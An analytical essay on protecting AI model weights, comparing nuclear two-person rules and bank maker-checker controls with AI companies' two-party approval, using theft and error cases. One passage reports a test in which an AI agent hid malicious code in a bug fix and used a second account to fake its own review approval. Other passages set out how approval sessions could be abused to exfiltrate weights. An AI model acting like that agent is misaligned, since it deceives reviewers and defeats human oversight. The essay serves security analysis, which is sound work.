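# Nuclear and banking approval rules as models for protecting AI model weights

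## Two-person approval for warheads, payments and model weights

Two-person approval requires a second authorized person to consent to a sensitive act. The US military applies it to work on nuclear weapons, and banks apply it to payments. In the 2020s, AI companies adopted it to guard model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. All three use it for much the same reason: two people together are less likely than one person alone to make a mistake, steal or act under threat.

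Warheads, payments and model weights differ enough that only some parts of the nuclear and banking rules work for weights. A warhead is a heavy object that can be in only one place. A payment is a ledger entry that a later entry can sometimes reverse. Weights are a computer file, and a thief who copies the file leaves the original where it was, so the owner may not notice the theft, and no one can be sure of recovering every copy.

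### What weights are and who handles them

A large language model consists of a long list of numbers, called weights, and a comparatively short program that combines them with the text a user sends. During training, the developer's computers run text through the model, measure how badly it predicts what comes next, and shift each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After many rounds, the weights hold nearly everything the model can do. A model with one trillion weights stored at two bytes each would take up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive.

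Anyone who has a model's weights file, a program to run it and enough suitable chips can use the model without its developer. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave this as the reason for guarding weights so closely. Many of its safeguards against misuse are separate from the model and run on machines the company controls. Classifier models check what users send and what Claude answers, and block a narrow range of dangerous material. Other monitors check the traffic afterwards. A thief who runs the weights on rented computers avoids these safeguards. The weights do carry the model's trained habit of refusing some requests, but fine-tuning, a further round of training on a small set of examples, can erode that habit. Anthropic notes in its own standard that this is likely to be easy.

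Restrictions on a model can depend heavily on safeguards outside its weights. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), on the security blog ai.rud.is, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have identical weights. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with broader blocking classifiers and limited Mythos 5 to invited organizations because of its hacking ability. Someone who stole the public model's weights would therefore also have the restricted model.

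Stolen access to a running model is a smaller loss than stolen weights, because the developer can revoke access but can't disable a copied file. In April 2026, contractors working for data-labeling firms used a weakness in a data-gathering platform to get an API key, a credential for sending requests to a model over a network. The key gave them access to Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had restricted, for roughly two weeks, according to ai.rud.is. Anthropic shut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it, and the contractors never reached any weights.

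Developers cannot simply lock the file away, because a good deal of daily work depends on it:

- Training. A training run saves copies of the weights at intervals, so that a crash does not destroy weeks of computation. Engineers restart runs from these copies, compare them and look for faults.
- Serving. To answer customers, machines in data centers must load the weights onto their chips. The model inventory in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), dated February, shows Claude running on the company's own service and on the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.
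- Fine-tuning. Staff start from existing weights and produce an altered set. The same inventory includes versions for national security customers, versions tuned by or for other customers, and internal models that produce training data.
- Interpretability. Researchers who study how a model arrives at its answers need to see the values inside it while it runs, and often the weights too. A chat window shows them neither.

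Model weights exist in many copies in many places, and several kinds of specialist have good reason to request access to them. Much of their work requires a machine to load the weights, but less of it requires a person to be able to read and copy the file. An access system that does not separate these two permissions will grant both.

### A warhead task, a payment and a request for weights

The US Defense Department's nuclear rule, called the two-person concept, forbids anyone to be alone with a nuclear weapon or with certain critical components. At least two authorized people must be present, and each must be able to detect an incorrect or unauthorized procedure in the task being performed. The Air Force also requires both people to be trained in nuclear safety and security, assigned to that particular task, and certified under a personnel reliability program. The program screens people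 for medical, psychological and behavioral warning signs and continues to monitor them afterwards.

Suppose two technicians have to replace a part in a nuclear weapon that wears out with age. A guard checks their names against an access list, and they go in together and follow a written procedure. Each keeps the weapon and the other technician in view. If one has to leave, either both leave or the work stops until a qualified replacement arrives. If one reaches for the wrong component, the other can step in and report the mistake.

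Because the definition includes the word "detect", a second person who could not tell correct maintenance from sabotage would not satisfy the rule for that task, however trustworthy. For most of a weapon's life, the rule is mainly there to ensure that a competent witness watches the entire act. The popular picture of two launch officers turning their keys together leaves out the witness and suggests that the rule is mainly about needing two people to carry out an action.

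Banks' version of two-person approval is the maker-checker rule, also called the four-eyes principle. One employee, the maker, enters the account to debit, the recipient, the amount, the currency and the date. The bank's software holds the payment in a queue for a second employee, the checker, who compares it with the customer's instruction or the invoice. If the recipient's account number has recently changed, the checker may telephone the customer on a number already on file. The checker then releases the payment or sends it back. The software blocks the maker's login from releasing the payment. Many banks require a more senior checker, or an additional one, for payments above a set amount.

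A checker can work apart from the maker because the full payment appears on the screen before it takes effect. Once the checker has approved sending $40,000 to a particular account, the maker cannot use that approval to send $400,000 somewhere else.

Anthropic's rule for weights, which it calls two-party control, has been part of its published safeguards since May 2025. Under the process Anthropic describes, an employee who needs access to weights proves his or her identity with a physical security key, a small device that is much harder to steal remotely than a password, and then writes a justification. A second party must authorize the request at the time it is made, so an earlier approval is not enough. The system then opens access for a limited period and closes it automatically.

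Like the maker-checker rule, the procedure runs through software and separates the requester from the approver. Like the nuclear rule, it governs access to a thing. But the approver sees less than a nuclear technician, who watches the act as it happens, or a bank checker, who sees it in full beforehand. In Anthropic's description, the approver sees a reason for the request and approves a period of access, and the request need not spell out what the requester will do in that time.

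Two-person approval works alongside other controls. Anthropic's February 2026 report listed ten, including egress limits (caps on how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights), a ban on unapproved devices, and hourly renewal of privileged logins. According to the entry on two-party control, a second employee must approve requests for weights and other sensitive resources. Anthropic withheld part of that entry from the public version for safety reasons, so outsiders cannot tell how the company chooses approvers or what it shows them.

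### The case for borrowing

In its July 2023 post *Frontier Model Security*, Anthropic argued that two-party control was necessary for advanced AI and should cover every system involved in developing, training, hosting and deploying the strongest models. In the design it recommended, nobody has permanent access to critical systems. Anyone who needs access asks a coworker for it, gives a business reason, and receives it for a limited time. Anthropic said large technology companies already worked this way to protect against both the most advanced attackers and insiders (people with legitimate access who misuse it, by choice or under pressure), and that young AI companies without large budgets could do the same. It also proposed that governments write the practice into their purchasing contracts, which would bind AI companies and cloud providers well before any general law did.

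In that post, Anthropic cited as precedents vaults that open only with two keys held by two people, and review rules in manufacturing, food safety, medical devices and financial reporting. It did not cite nuclear weapons. That comparison came from advocates of binding security standards, who argued that industries with similarly high stakes already had practices that worked against hostile attacks, and that AI companies could adopt these, with nuclear two-party control as a first step.

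There is a good deal to be said for this. Without the rule, an attacker who takes over one well-placed account has the weights. With it, the attacker must also get a request past a second person, and the attempt leaves a written record with a time and a stated reason. Anthropic rested its 2025 case mainly on these points: one compromised account becomes less likely to expose the weights, and security staff have fewer open doors to watch. The gain depends on how closely the approver looks. Take an attacker who controls one account and writes a plausible request. If approvers refuse nine such requests in ten, the rule removes 90% of the danger from that request; if they accept nine in ten, it removes 10%. (Both figures are illustrative, and an attacker who can try again does better than either.)

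Anthropic's 2023 post is weaker as evidence that two-person approval stops thieves. It cites the rule's wide use in other industries, which shows that organizations can work under it, but gives no count of thefts prevented. Most of its precedents also come from quality control, where a reviewer, such as one in food safety, is usually looking for honest errors or doctored records rather than signs that a colleague is about to steal a file.

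The think tank RAND gave the discussion a common scale in 2024, in its report *Securing AI Model Weights*. It advised developers to gather all copies of their weights onto a small number of closely monitored systems, to cut the number of people with access, to harden the interfaces through which staff use the models, and to set up programs against insider threats. Much of this has since become ordinary vocabulary in company policies. The report also defined five security levels, each named for the attackers that a system at that level could probably stop:

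- SL1: amateurs.
- SL2: professionals making opportunistic attempts with modest resources.
- SL3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders.
- SL4: the standard operations of the most capable state hacking organizations.
- SL5: the same organizations when they make the theft a top priority.

RAND groups attackers by what they can achieve, and it places insiders at the third level, below any state. An employee who already has a login can do without much of the skill an outside gang would need.

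### The insiders Anthropic leaves out

Anthropic's published standard, AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), does not reach that third level for insiders. The company first applied it in May 2025 with the release of Claude Opus 4. The standard is meant to provide high protection against most attackers who try to steal weights, including criminal groups, terrorist organizations, corporate spies and "basic" insiders. It does not cover "sophisticated" insiders or states that target the company specifically.

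Anthropic distinguishes basic from sophisticated insiders by their access to the systems that process weights. The word "sophisticated" is therefore misleading, because the definition doesn't depend on skill. A basic insider has neither permanent nor temporary access to those systems, while a sophisticated insider has permanent access or "can request time-limited access".

The standard therefore does not commit Anthropic to stopping anyone who is entitled to request access through two-party control. The commitment covers outsiders who have hijacked an employee's account and employees who have no work reason to access the weights. Anthropic may well stop some dishonest researchers too, since they would still have to find a reason for access and persuade a colleague. In 2023 the company recommended the same control partly as a remedy for insider risk, but its public documents do not explain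 how much it thinks the control reduces that risk.

Who counts as an "insider" is also in dispute. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a critical essay, takes the word to mean people who work at Anthropic. On that reading, the exclusion does not cover staff at Amazon or Google, whose data centers hold Claude's weights, so Anthropic must protect the weights against them unless another exclusion applies. The 2025 text gives this reading some support, because its list of covered groups uses the phrase "internal employees" and the definitions of basic and sophisticated insiders appear in a note to that phrase. But those definitions are based on access and do not specify an employer.

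In its February 2026 report, Anthropic again put sophisticated insiders out of scope, using the same definition, and wrote that defending against them and against state attackers would take more investment in security than it had made so far. The second report, in August, kept the exclusion, according to ai.rud.is. In that report, Anthropic acknowledged that no leading AI developer, itself included, met the higher bar. Two-party approval was again among ten listed controls, and Anthropic had redacted caveats on six of them without identifying which.

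The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends much stricter controls for the industry as a whole. Once AI systems can fully automate the work of top research teams or dramatically speed it up, it recommends that a developer be able to argue strongly that even malicious employees with the highest access could not get significant help toward a catastrophe. Controls should bind everyone, including the chief executive. The policy also calls for security roughly at RAND's SL4. Anthropic presents all this as a goal for the industry that it cannot commit to meeting alone.

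In the October 2026 update to its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic wrote that its systems could plausibly reach that point as soon as early 2027. By January 1, 2027, the company aims to have central records of all critical AI development work and to use AI to search them for worrying behavior by insiders, both human and AI. A broader program to harden internal systems against weight theft runs to July 2027. If Anthropic's systems do reach that point in early 2027, the recommendation will apply before that program is due to finish.

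### What the older rules take for granted

Two-person rules succeed in arsenals and banks partly because of the conditions around them. The people who wrote the rules could count on those conditions and seldom had to state them.

In both nuclear weapons handling and banking, somebody notices a loss, usually while there is still time to act. An inventory will show that a warhead is missing. A wrong payment turns up when the bank reconciles its accounts or a customer complains, and the bank can ask the receiving bank to freeze or return the money. It often gets some back, though less as the hours pass. Nobody can undo a detonation, but fences, armed guards and coded locks on many weapons back up the two technicians, so there is still time to intervene after a wrong act in a maintenance bay. Copying model weights leaves the original in place, so any traces are in access logs and network records,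 and by the time somebody reads them the file may be on another continent.

The older rules also require consent for a specific act, such as one payment to one recipient or one written maintenance procedure on one weapon, so any departure from what was approved is visible. A researcher often cannot say in advance which parts of a model an experiment will touch. "Debugging a training run" may honestly describe an afternoon's work, but a thief could plausibly give the same description.

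Two-person approval also depends on the approver's independence. Banks try to ensure that checkers have no stake in the payments they release. The armed forces cannot keep crew members from knowing each other, so they screen both and keep screening them. Under Anthropic's 2023 design, the approver is a coworker, who may share the requester's project, manager and deadline. In software, the same person or AI agent may also control both accounts. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran a hacking exercise in which the models had internet access and their usual safeguards were removed. According to ai.rud.is, one AI agent targeted a real open-source project. It hid malicious code inside a genuine bug fix, submitted the change for review, and used another account it controlled to fake an approval. Physical security keys make this much harder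 inside a company, but they do not stop a real colleague who is inclined to help the requester.

Finally, refusing a request must not do too much harm. A checker who cannot find the invoice leaves the payment in the queue until morning, and the bank may lose a fee or annoy a customer. A maintenance crew that is unsure of a step can stop and call a supervisor, because the weapon is in storage and the work can wait. In an AI company, a refusal may delay an experiment on very expensive computers while competitors work on the same problem. Anthropic conceded in 2023 that security can reduce productivity, but expected that ingenuity would keep the loss small. In October 2026 it reported that most of the effort in its trial of highly isolated research environments had gone into running real workloads to find out how much the environments would reduce productivity.

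## Noticing and undoing a wrong approval

Any approver will sometimes pass a request they should have refused. Banks and nuclear forces expect this, so they run further controls after approval to find and correct mistakes. These controls let a bank tolerate checkers who miss things, but they rely on properties of money and warheads that a computer file lacks.

### Three payments that went wrong

On August 11, 2020, Citibank meant to pay $7.8 million in interest to the lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon, but it also sent them $894 million of its own money. The fullest account is *Citibank v. Brigade* (2022), a ruling by the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York. Citibank administered a $1.8 billion loan to Revlon, collecting the company's payments and passing them on to the lenders. In the bank's software, the easiest way to pay the interest that day was to enter the whole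 loan as if Revlon were paying it off, and to direct the principal into an internal account so that it never left the bank. Keeping the principal in the bank required filling in three fields, but the maker, the employee who entered the payment, filled in only one.

Citibank required three people for such a payment: a maker, a checker and a senior manager. The third person added no protection, because all three wrongly believed that the one field was enough. The manager approved the payment by email and remarked that the principal was going to the internal account. When the checker released the payment, he saw a warning that funds would leave the bank, but it did not show the amount. He expected the interest to leave, so he clicked "yes".

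At about nine the next morning, the same checker began his routine reconciliation, comparing the previous day's credits and debits, and soon found very large discrepancies. The evening before, he had judged the payment by what he thought the settings meant. Now he could see how much money had actually gone without needing to understand the settings. He and his colleagues first suspected a technical fault and took several hours to find the real cause. At about 2:25 p.m., some 20 hours after the payment, Citibank began asking the lenders to return the principal.

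Managers acting for about 200 lenders returned roughly $385 million, or 43% of the mistaken payment. Ten firms, whose clients had received about $500 million, refused. Revlon was thought to be deeply insolvent and its loan was trading at 20 to 30 cents on the dollar, so the mistake had gotten these lenders out of a bad investment three years before the loan was due. Citibank sued six days after the payment, and the trial court froze the money while it heard the case. In 2021 that court let the firms keep the money, under a New York rule that protects creditors who are paid what they are owed and have no notice that the payer has made a mistake. The appeals court overturned the decision in September 2022, holding that the firms did have notice and that Revlon did not yet owe them the principal.

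Citibank had waited more than two years for that ruling. It could sue because it knew who had received the money, a New York court could order those firms to return it, and any money returned would reduce the bank's loss by the same amount.

Its parent company, Citigroup, made a far larger mistake in April 2024 and undid it the same day. It credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280. According to *Citigroup’s $81 trillion mistake is a warning* (Lake, 2025), two employees missed the error before a third caught it. The third noticed a problem with the bank's account balances 90 minutes after the credit went through, and the bank reversed the entry several hours later. No money left Citigroup, according to ARY News' *Citigroup mistakenly credits customer account with $81 trillion* (2025). In banking this counts as a "near miss", which Quartz explained as a case where a bank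 processes the wrong amount but is able to recover it.

The $81 trillion credit was unusually easy to notice and fix, because the sum was more than thirty times Citigroup's total assets and the bank could correct its own books without asking anyone. A mistaken credit of $28,000 might have stayed on the books much longer.

In February 2016, hackers got into the systems of Bangladesh's central bank and sent 35 payment instructions to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, where the central bank kept dollars. The instructions totaled $951 million, according to a timeline by the Philippine Center for Investigative Journalism (PCIJ, 2020). The hackers used the central bank's own credentials on SWIFT, the network banks use to send each other payment orders, so the messages looked to the New York Fed like payments the central bank had already approved.

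The New York Fed paid five of the 35 orders, worth $101 million, The Daily Star reported, and by luck did not pay the rest. The thieves were using accounts at a bank branch on Jupiter Street in Manila, and Jupiter was also the name of an oil tanker and a shipping company under US sanctions against Iran. The match led staff to look harder at the orders, which had also been formatted incorrectly at first and were mostly for payments to individuals. A person familiar with the Fed's handling of the case told Das and Spicer, who examined the theft for Reuters, that it was a "total fluke" that the Fed did not pay out the whole sum.

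One of the five payments, for $20 million, was meant for a supposed foundation in Sri Lanka, but the thieves had misspelled the word as "fundation". According to The Daily Star's *How millions from the Bangladesh Bank heist disappeared*, the misspelling prompted Deutsche Bank, which was passing the money along, and a Sri Lankan bank to contact Bangladesh. The banks canceled the payment and returned the money.

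The other four payments, $81 million in all, reached accounts in Manila that someone had opened under false names in May 2015 and left unused. To delay discovery, the thieves also struck as the Bangladeshi weekend began and used malware to disable the printer that gave the central bank a paper record of its SWIFT messages. By the time the Manila bank acted on a request to stop the money, about $58 million was gone. Investigators traced the laundering to Philippine casinos. About $18 million had come back by August 2016, according to Fortune (2016). On November 25, 2026, more than ten years after the theft, the news site bdnews24.com reported that the official Bangladeshi investigation's report had been postponed for the hundredth time.

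The thieves requested $951 million, and the banks kept or recovered all but about $63 million of it. Most of the protection came from the pause between a valid-looking instruction and the payment itself. The banks were much worse at getting money back once it had reached a thief, and they recovered only about $38 million of the $101 million that the New York Fed released.

### Counts, seals and locks

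Arsenals can discover a stolen warhead by counting their stock. They give every weapon a serial number, record each transfer between units, and repeat the count at intervals. They can also put numbered seals on containers and doors. Anyone who opens one has to break the seal, and an inspector can see the damage or a mismatched number. Counts and seals cannot stop a thief, but they can shorten the time before somebody starts searching.

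Locks inside a nuclear weapon give searchers more time to recover it if it is stolen. In 1962 President Kennedy ordered these locks, called permissive action links, for US nuclear weapons stationed in Europe, and the United States later added them to many others. The lock blocks part of the arming process until someone enters the right code. Later designs shut the weapon down after a limited number of wrong codes, and in some weapons the crew can disable important parts if they are about to lose control of it. A thief without the code has a dangerous object that will not work as a bomb. The thief might take it apart for the nuclear material, but that requires expertise, equipment and a good deal of time, while much of the US government searches for it.

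The US Air Force accidentally tested part of this system in 2007. On August 29, airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota loaded twelve cruise missiles onto a B-52 bomber bound for Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana, where the Air Force was sending that type of missile for retirement. All twelve should have carried dummy warheads, but six carried real nuclear warheads. Minot stored both kinds of missile together, and one crew after another skipped the checks that would have told them apart. The bomber's navigator inspected only the missiles under one wing, all of which had dummy warheads.

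Nobody noticed for about 36 hours that six nuclear warheads were missing. The aircraft carrying them stood at Minot overnight without the guards that nuclear weapons require. It flew to Louisiana the next morning and stood at Barksdale for about nine hours, until a ground crew that had come to unload it looked closely and realized the missiles were nuclear-armed.

The Minot incident is poor evidence that inventories are reliable, because nobody at Minot counted the warheads in those 36 hours. It was also not a theft, so it did not test the locks. But once the Barksdale crew noticed the mistake, the Air Force could undo it completely. It put guards around the aircraft, took back the six warheads, and could be sure it had them all. With a weights file, finding the original intact after 36 hours would not have shown whether anyone had copied it.

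### When the original stays in the safe

John Walker, a US Navy communications specialist, began selling the Navy's cipher keys to the Soviet Union in 1967. The Navy learned from his case that an inventory gives little protection against copying. The keys were lists of settings for the Navy's encryption machines. Ships that set their machines to the same day's key could read each other's messages, and so could anyone else with that key and a suitable machine.

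The Navy guarded these lists as physical objects. It numbered them, made people sign for them, and had them destroyed on schedule after use. Walker was authorized to handle them. He photographed them with a miniature camera and put them back, so the next count found nothing missing. Before he retired from the Navy in 1976, he recruited a friend, Jerry Whitworth, who had similar access and kept supplying copies. Walker later recruited his brother and his son.

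The spy ring lasted until 1985. It was exposed by Walker's former wife, who reported him to the FBI, and not by any inventory. A KGB officer who defected that year said the keys had let the Soviet Union read more than a million messages.

After the arrests, the US military adopted stricter rules, called "two-person integrity", for its most sensitive keys. Two authorized people must be present whenever anyone handles them. The safe has two combination locks, and nobody may know both combinations. These rules are a closer precedent for model weights than the rule for warheads, because they protect information that a person can copy in seconds without removing anything. Their designers could not count on noticing a theft afterwards, so they required a witness whenever someone could copy the keys.

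The rule fails if the second person agrees to look away, and Walker had talked three people into helping him. There is also no public count of the thefts it has prevented.

The Navy's one remedy was to change its keys. Most keys were good for only a day, so Walker and Whitworth had to keep stealing them for years, and every delivery was another chance to get caught. New keys stopped the Soviet Union from reading new messages, though it could still read the old ones it had recorded. An AI company cannot do this with weights. A stolen copy keeps working even if the company trains a new model, so the thief needs to steal the weights only once.

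### Access that ends and files that stay out

Anthropic learned of the contractors' unauthorized use of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 from an outside tip, and that day it closed the route they had found. By then the route had been open for several weeks, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), and Mythos Preview had run there without the classifiers that block help with biological weapons.

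The episode may be the one Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) had described on April 21. It reported that a few members of a private online forum had been using the model regularly since the day Anthropic announced it. Fortune (2026) added that one of them was a contractor. Neither account establishes whether it was the same group.

Anthropic could end the access because the model had never left machines it controlled, and it could read logs of what the contractors had asked. But it could not undo any distillation, which means using a model's answers to train another model. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report*, his commentary on the company's August report, that this was his main worry about the incident. Anyone who had saved enough answers could go on training with them after the key stopped working. A distilled model is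 usually an imperfect imitation, so the loss would be smaller than losing the weights, but just as permanent.

Logs help only when the company keeps them and somebody reads them. On the same contractor platforms, a setting meant for internal use had switched off both the biological-weapons classifiers and the logging of flagged traffic. The Next Web reported that this lasted eleven months and covered about 133 million exchanges by roughly 50,000 people. Anthropic later had another model search the raw transcripts, and staff who read the most worrying ones found no clear misuse. The company concluded that other undiscovered gaps of the same kind had become more likely. An AI company's equivalent of the bank's morning reconciliation can therefore be missing for most of a year before anyone notices.

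Nobody has managed to recall model weights once they were public. RAND (2024) counted one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had "irreversibly leaked". Its examples were Meta's LLaMA and a model from the French company Mistral.

Meta announced LLaMA in February 2023 and gave the weights to researchers whose applications it approved case by case. About a week later, someone posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan. The link used BitTorrent, a system in which everyone who downloads a file can also share pieces of it with others, so there was no central server for Meta to shut down. Meta asked some websites to remove copies, but this didn't remove the copies people had already downloaded.

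In January 2024, a user posted a large language model to a public site for sharing AI models, and people who tried it noticed that its answers resembled those of Mistral's models. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked a compressed version of an older Mistral model. Mistral had put a watermark in it, a hidden pattern that identifies a copy. A watermark can help a company find out who leaked a file, but the company still can't recover the file.

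In both cases, the company had deliberately given the weights to outsiders. Meta's approvals are an especially clear warning because its reviewers screened the applicants. Once approved, applicants had a file they could copy, and Meta had no later step to stop the copying.

### How much more careful the approver has to be

A simple formula ties the approver's mistakes to what follows them:

expected loss = malicious attempts × slip probability × value × (1 − recoverable fraction)

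The slip probability is the chance that a malicious request gets approved. The recoverable fraction is the share of the loss that the organization can undo. It depends on whether anyone notices in time and how much can still be saved when they do.

In an illustrative example, a bank receives ten malicious payment requests a year, each for $100 million, and its checkers approve 2% of them. If the bank can recover 95% of a wrong payment, its expected loss is 10 × 0.02 × $100 million × 0.05, or $1 million a year. An AI company with equally careful approvers also receives ten malicious requests a year, each for a model worth $100 million. Because it can recover nothing, its expected loss is $20 million a year. To reduce that to $1 million, its approvers must make this mistake 20 times less often, approving one malicious request in 1,000 instead of one in 50.

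In general, the approver of weights has to slip 1 ÷ (1 − recoverable fraction) times less often than the approver of an equally valuable payment. The result changes a great deal with the recoverable fraction, as the bank cases show:

| Payment | Recoverable fraction | How many times less often an approver of weights must slip |
|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh Bank, out of the $101 million released | 38% | 1.6 |
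| Revlon, out of the $894 million, before the lawsuit | 43% | 1.8 |
| Bangladesh Bank, out of the $951 million requested | 93% | 15 |
| Illustrative payment | 95% | 20 |

The factor of 20 applies to a bank whose later controls work well. If a thief already has the money, as in the top row, a bank is not much better off than an AI company that has lost its weights. Some transfers, such as cryptocurrency payments, don't go through a bank that could reverse them. The Revlon row also understates what a court can do, since the 2022 ruling removed the investment firms' legal ground for keeping the other $500 million. But those firms had known addresses, and people who steal money or weights seldom stay within a court's reach.

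The formula also assumes that the payment and the model are equally valuable, but the value of model weights is hard to estimate. When a bank pays the wrong person, most of the loss falls on the bank or its customer, whereas much of the harm from a stolen model could fall on people unconnected to the developer, such as the victims of a cyberattack. A developer that counts only its own lost sales will undervalue the weights in the formula and tolerate too many mistakes.

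A slip probability of one in 1,000 is hard to achieve and hard to verify, especially as approvers tend to make more mistakes when they handle more requests. A company could test its approvers by sending them fake malicious requests and counting how many they approve. If they refuse every one, the 95% upper confidence bound on the slip probability is about three divided by the number of tests. Showing that approvers slip less than 2% of the time therefore takes about 150 tests without a miss, and showing less than 0.1% takes about 3,000. The approvers would have to believe that each request was real, and few companies could run 3,000 tests without them noticing.

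### Whether stolen weights go stale

One objection is that this overstates the harm of stealing weights. A stolen dollar keeps most of its value for years, but better models soon replace a stolen one, and the thief needs expensive computers to use it at all.

Past leaks give some support to the point about aging. In July 2023, less than five months after the LLaMA leak, Meta released its successor, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download, and after that few people had reason to want the leaked files. Mistral said the model that leaked from it was already old. Development has been quick since then too. By August 2026, four months after the contractors used Mythos Preview, Anthropic had followed it with Mythos 5 and had an internal model somewhat more capable than that.

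In the formula, aging lowers the model's value but does not raise the recoverable fraction. If a model's usefulness to a thief halves every six months (again, an illustrative figure), a thief who has the weights can collect the equivalent of nearly nine months' use at the starting level. A thief who has only a key collects about 5% of that total if the developer cuts off the key after two weeks. This saves the other 95%, as in the example of the payment. If the weights are stolen, the developer can save none of the value and can only wait for the model to age.

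How quickly a stolen model loses value also depends on what the thief wants it for. A competitor who wants to sell access to the best model available has perhaps a few months. But a model that can help someone make a biological weapon does not lose that ability when a better model comes out. Hacking ability is somewhere in between, since its value falls as defenders repair the flaws the model could exploit. In Project Glasswing, selected organizations used Mythos Preview to check their software and found 10,000 critical flaws in a month, according to The Next Web. A thief with the weights would have been most dangerous in the weeks before defenders repaired those flaws, and the model's later loss of value would not have helped anyone attacked in that time.

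The cost of hardware is a weaker objection. RAND listed only two things a thief needs besides the weights. One is the model's architecture (the design of the program that uses the weights), which a thief might be able to work out from the structure of the weights. The other is computing power, which RAND estimated in 2024 to cost less than $5 per roughly 750,000 words. Training a comparable model reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

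A very large model needs more than a laptop. The two-terabyte model from the earlier example would fit in the memory of sixteen AI chips with 141 gigabytes each. At an illustrative rent of $3 per chip per hour, the chips would cost about $35,000 a month, which the $81 million that thieves took from Bangladesh's central bank would cover for more than 190 years. Sixteen chips could serve a small group of users, but nowhere near the millions of customers the developer serves.

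The Soviet Union had a similar problem with Walker's keys, which were useless without the right encryption machines. Walker sold it technical manuals, and in January 1968 North Korea captured the USS Pueblo, an American intelligence ship carrying several of the machines. A state that wants to use what it has stolen will usually find the equipment. High hardware costs mainly keep out amateurs and small gangs, who are also the least likely to get hold of the weights.

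## What an approval lets the requester do

A developer cannot recover a stolen copy of its weights, so an approval rule has to prevent the copying. Its effectiveness depends partly on how much one approval covers. A bank checker approves one payment, and a nuclear technician approves one maintenance task. Someone who approves access to weights usually grants it for a period of time, during which the requester can do many things that were not in the request.

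### Acts and sessions

A computer session, unlike nuclear maintenance, usually has no written procedure or witness. The approver decides whether the requester should have access, and the computer then carries out any command that access permits. The automatic deadline in Anthropic's two-party control limits how long a dishonest requester has access, but not what the requester can do during that time.

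Some approvals at AI companies cover a specific act. Anthropic requires additional reviews of some changes to the code repositories that hold its weights and security systems. A reviewer can read the exact lines that will take effect, much as a bank checker reads a payment. Approvers of weight access could likewise approve particular programs. This would be hard to do for debugging, because a researcher often chooses each command after seeing the last one's output.

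### Four hours to debug a checkpoint

Suppose a training run crashes, and the model performs worse after the restart. A researcher asks for four hours of access to the last checkpoint, a copy of the weights saved during training, to find out why. In this illustrative case, the approver sees:

- the researcher's name, confirmed by a physical security key
- the checkpoint the researcher wants to open
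- the length of the session
- a reason, such as "performance dropped after restart, checking for damaged values"

The approver can check that the run crashed and that the researcher works on it, but a researcher who planned to steal the checkpoint would pass both checks.

AI companies do not generally publish which commands their sessions permit. The table shows what ordinary debugging would probably require, and what could reveal a thief who used the same permissions.

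| What the session permits | Why debugging needs it | What would reveal a theft |
|---|---|---|
| Reading every weight in the checkpoint | To find damaged values | Very little: the log shows an approved person reading an approved file |
| Saving another copy on the company's machines | To test a repair without touching the original | A list of authorized copies, if somebody compares it with the disks |
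| Starting programs on other machines | To repeat the training step that failed | A program still running after the session closes |
| Sending results to a laptop | To study graphs and error messages | An unusually large amount of outgoing data |

Four hours is far more time than a thief needs. An ordinary data center connection, at ten gigabits per second, could move a two-terabyte checkpoint in about 27 minutes. To prevent this with a deadline alone, the company would have to close every session sooner than that, which would leave researchers little time for debugging. A patient thief could also spread the theft over 50 sessions, taking 40 gigabytes in each. Each approver would see one reasonable request, and nobody would notice the pattern without adding up the data that left across all the sessions.

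The most promising sign of a theft is therefore the outgoing data. In 2025 Anthropic described its egress limits as preliminary, and said it expected them to eventually be low enough to make it very difficult for a thief to get the weights out before being noticed. It also used automated alerts for suspicious activity and honeypots, which are decoys that nobody has a legitimate reason to open. A decoy can expose an intruder who is searching for the weights, but it would not expose the researcher in this example, who knows where the checkpoint is and has permission to open it.

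Security staff can compare the written reason for a request with what the requester does during the session. If a researcher asked to look for damaged values but spent the first half hour sending large files elsewhere, staff can ask about those transfers. They need to make the comparison while the session is still open, because afterwards it can only help them find out who took the file.

### Three signatures at Bybit

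On February 21, 2025, thieves stole about $1.5 billion from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, after three of its authorized signers approved the transaction that made the theft possible. Bybit kept the money in a "cold" wallet, whose signing keys stay off the internet. The wallet was a program on the Ethereum blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain, and it carried out only instructions with three signatures. Bybit prepared and signed these instructions on a website run by Safe, a supplier of wallet software. That day the signers meant to make a routine transfer to another Bybit wallet, according to The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine*.

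The attackers had broken into the computer of a Safe developer and changed the code that the website ran in users' browsers. Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025), in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, worked out what the altered code did:

1. It checked whether the user was one of Bybit's signers. For anyone else, the site worked normally.
2. It set aside the transfer that the signer had meant to approve and sent a different transaction to the signer's wallet for signature.
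3. Once it had the signature, it put the original transfer back, so that the next signer would see nothing unusual on the website.

The three signers thought they were approving one payment, but the transaction they signed gave the attackers control of everything in Bybit's wallet. It called a function named "transfer", with an amount of zero, in a program the attackers had written. The function moved no money. It overwrote the entry that determined which program controlled the wallet. The new entry pointed to another of the attackers' programs, which let them empty the wallet.

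An attentive signer had some chance of noticing that something was wrong. A signer can use a hardware wallet, a small separate device that holds the signing key and may show the transaction on its own screen. According to Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*, the signers approved without checking the full details on the device. Carelessness is at most part of the explanation, though, because the details were hard to interpret. One setting had changed from 0 to 1, which allowed an outside program to rewrite the wallet's records, and the rest of the instruction was a long string of characters that people cannot read unaided. Bybit had used the same setting for a legitimate transfer on January 14. Rivas and colleagues did not know which devices the signers had, and some models would have shown even less.

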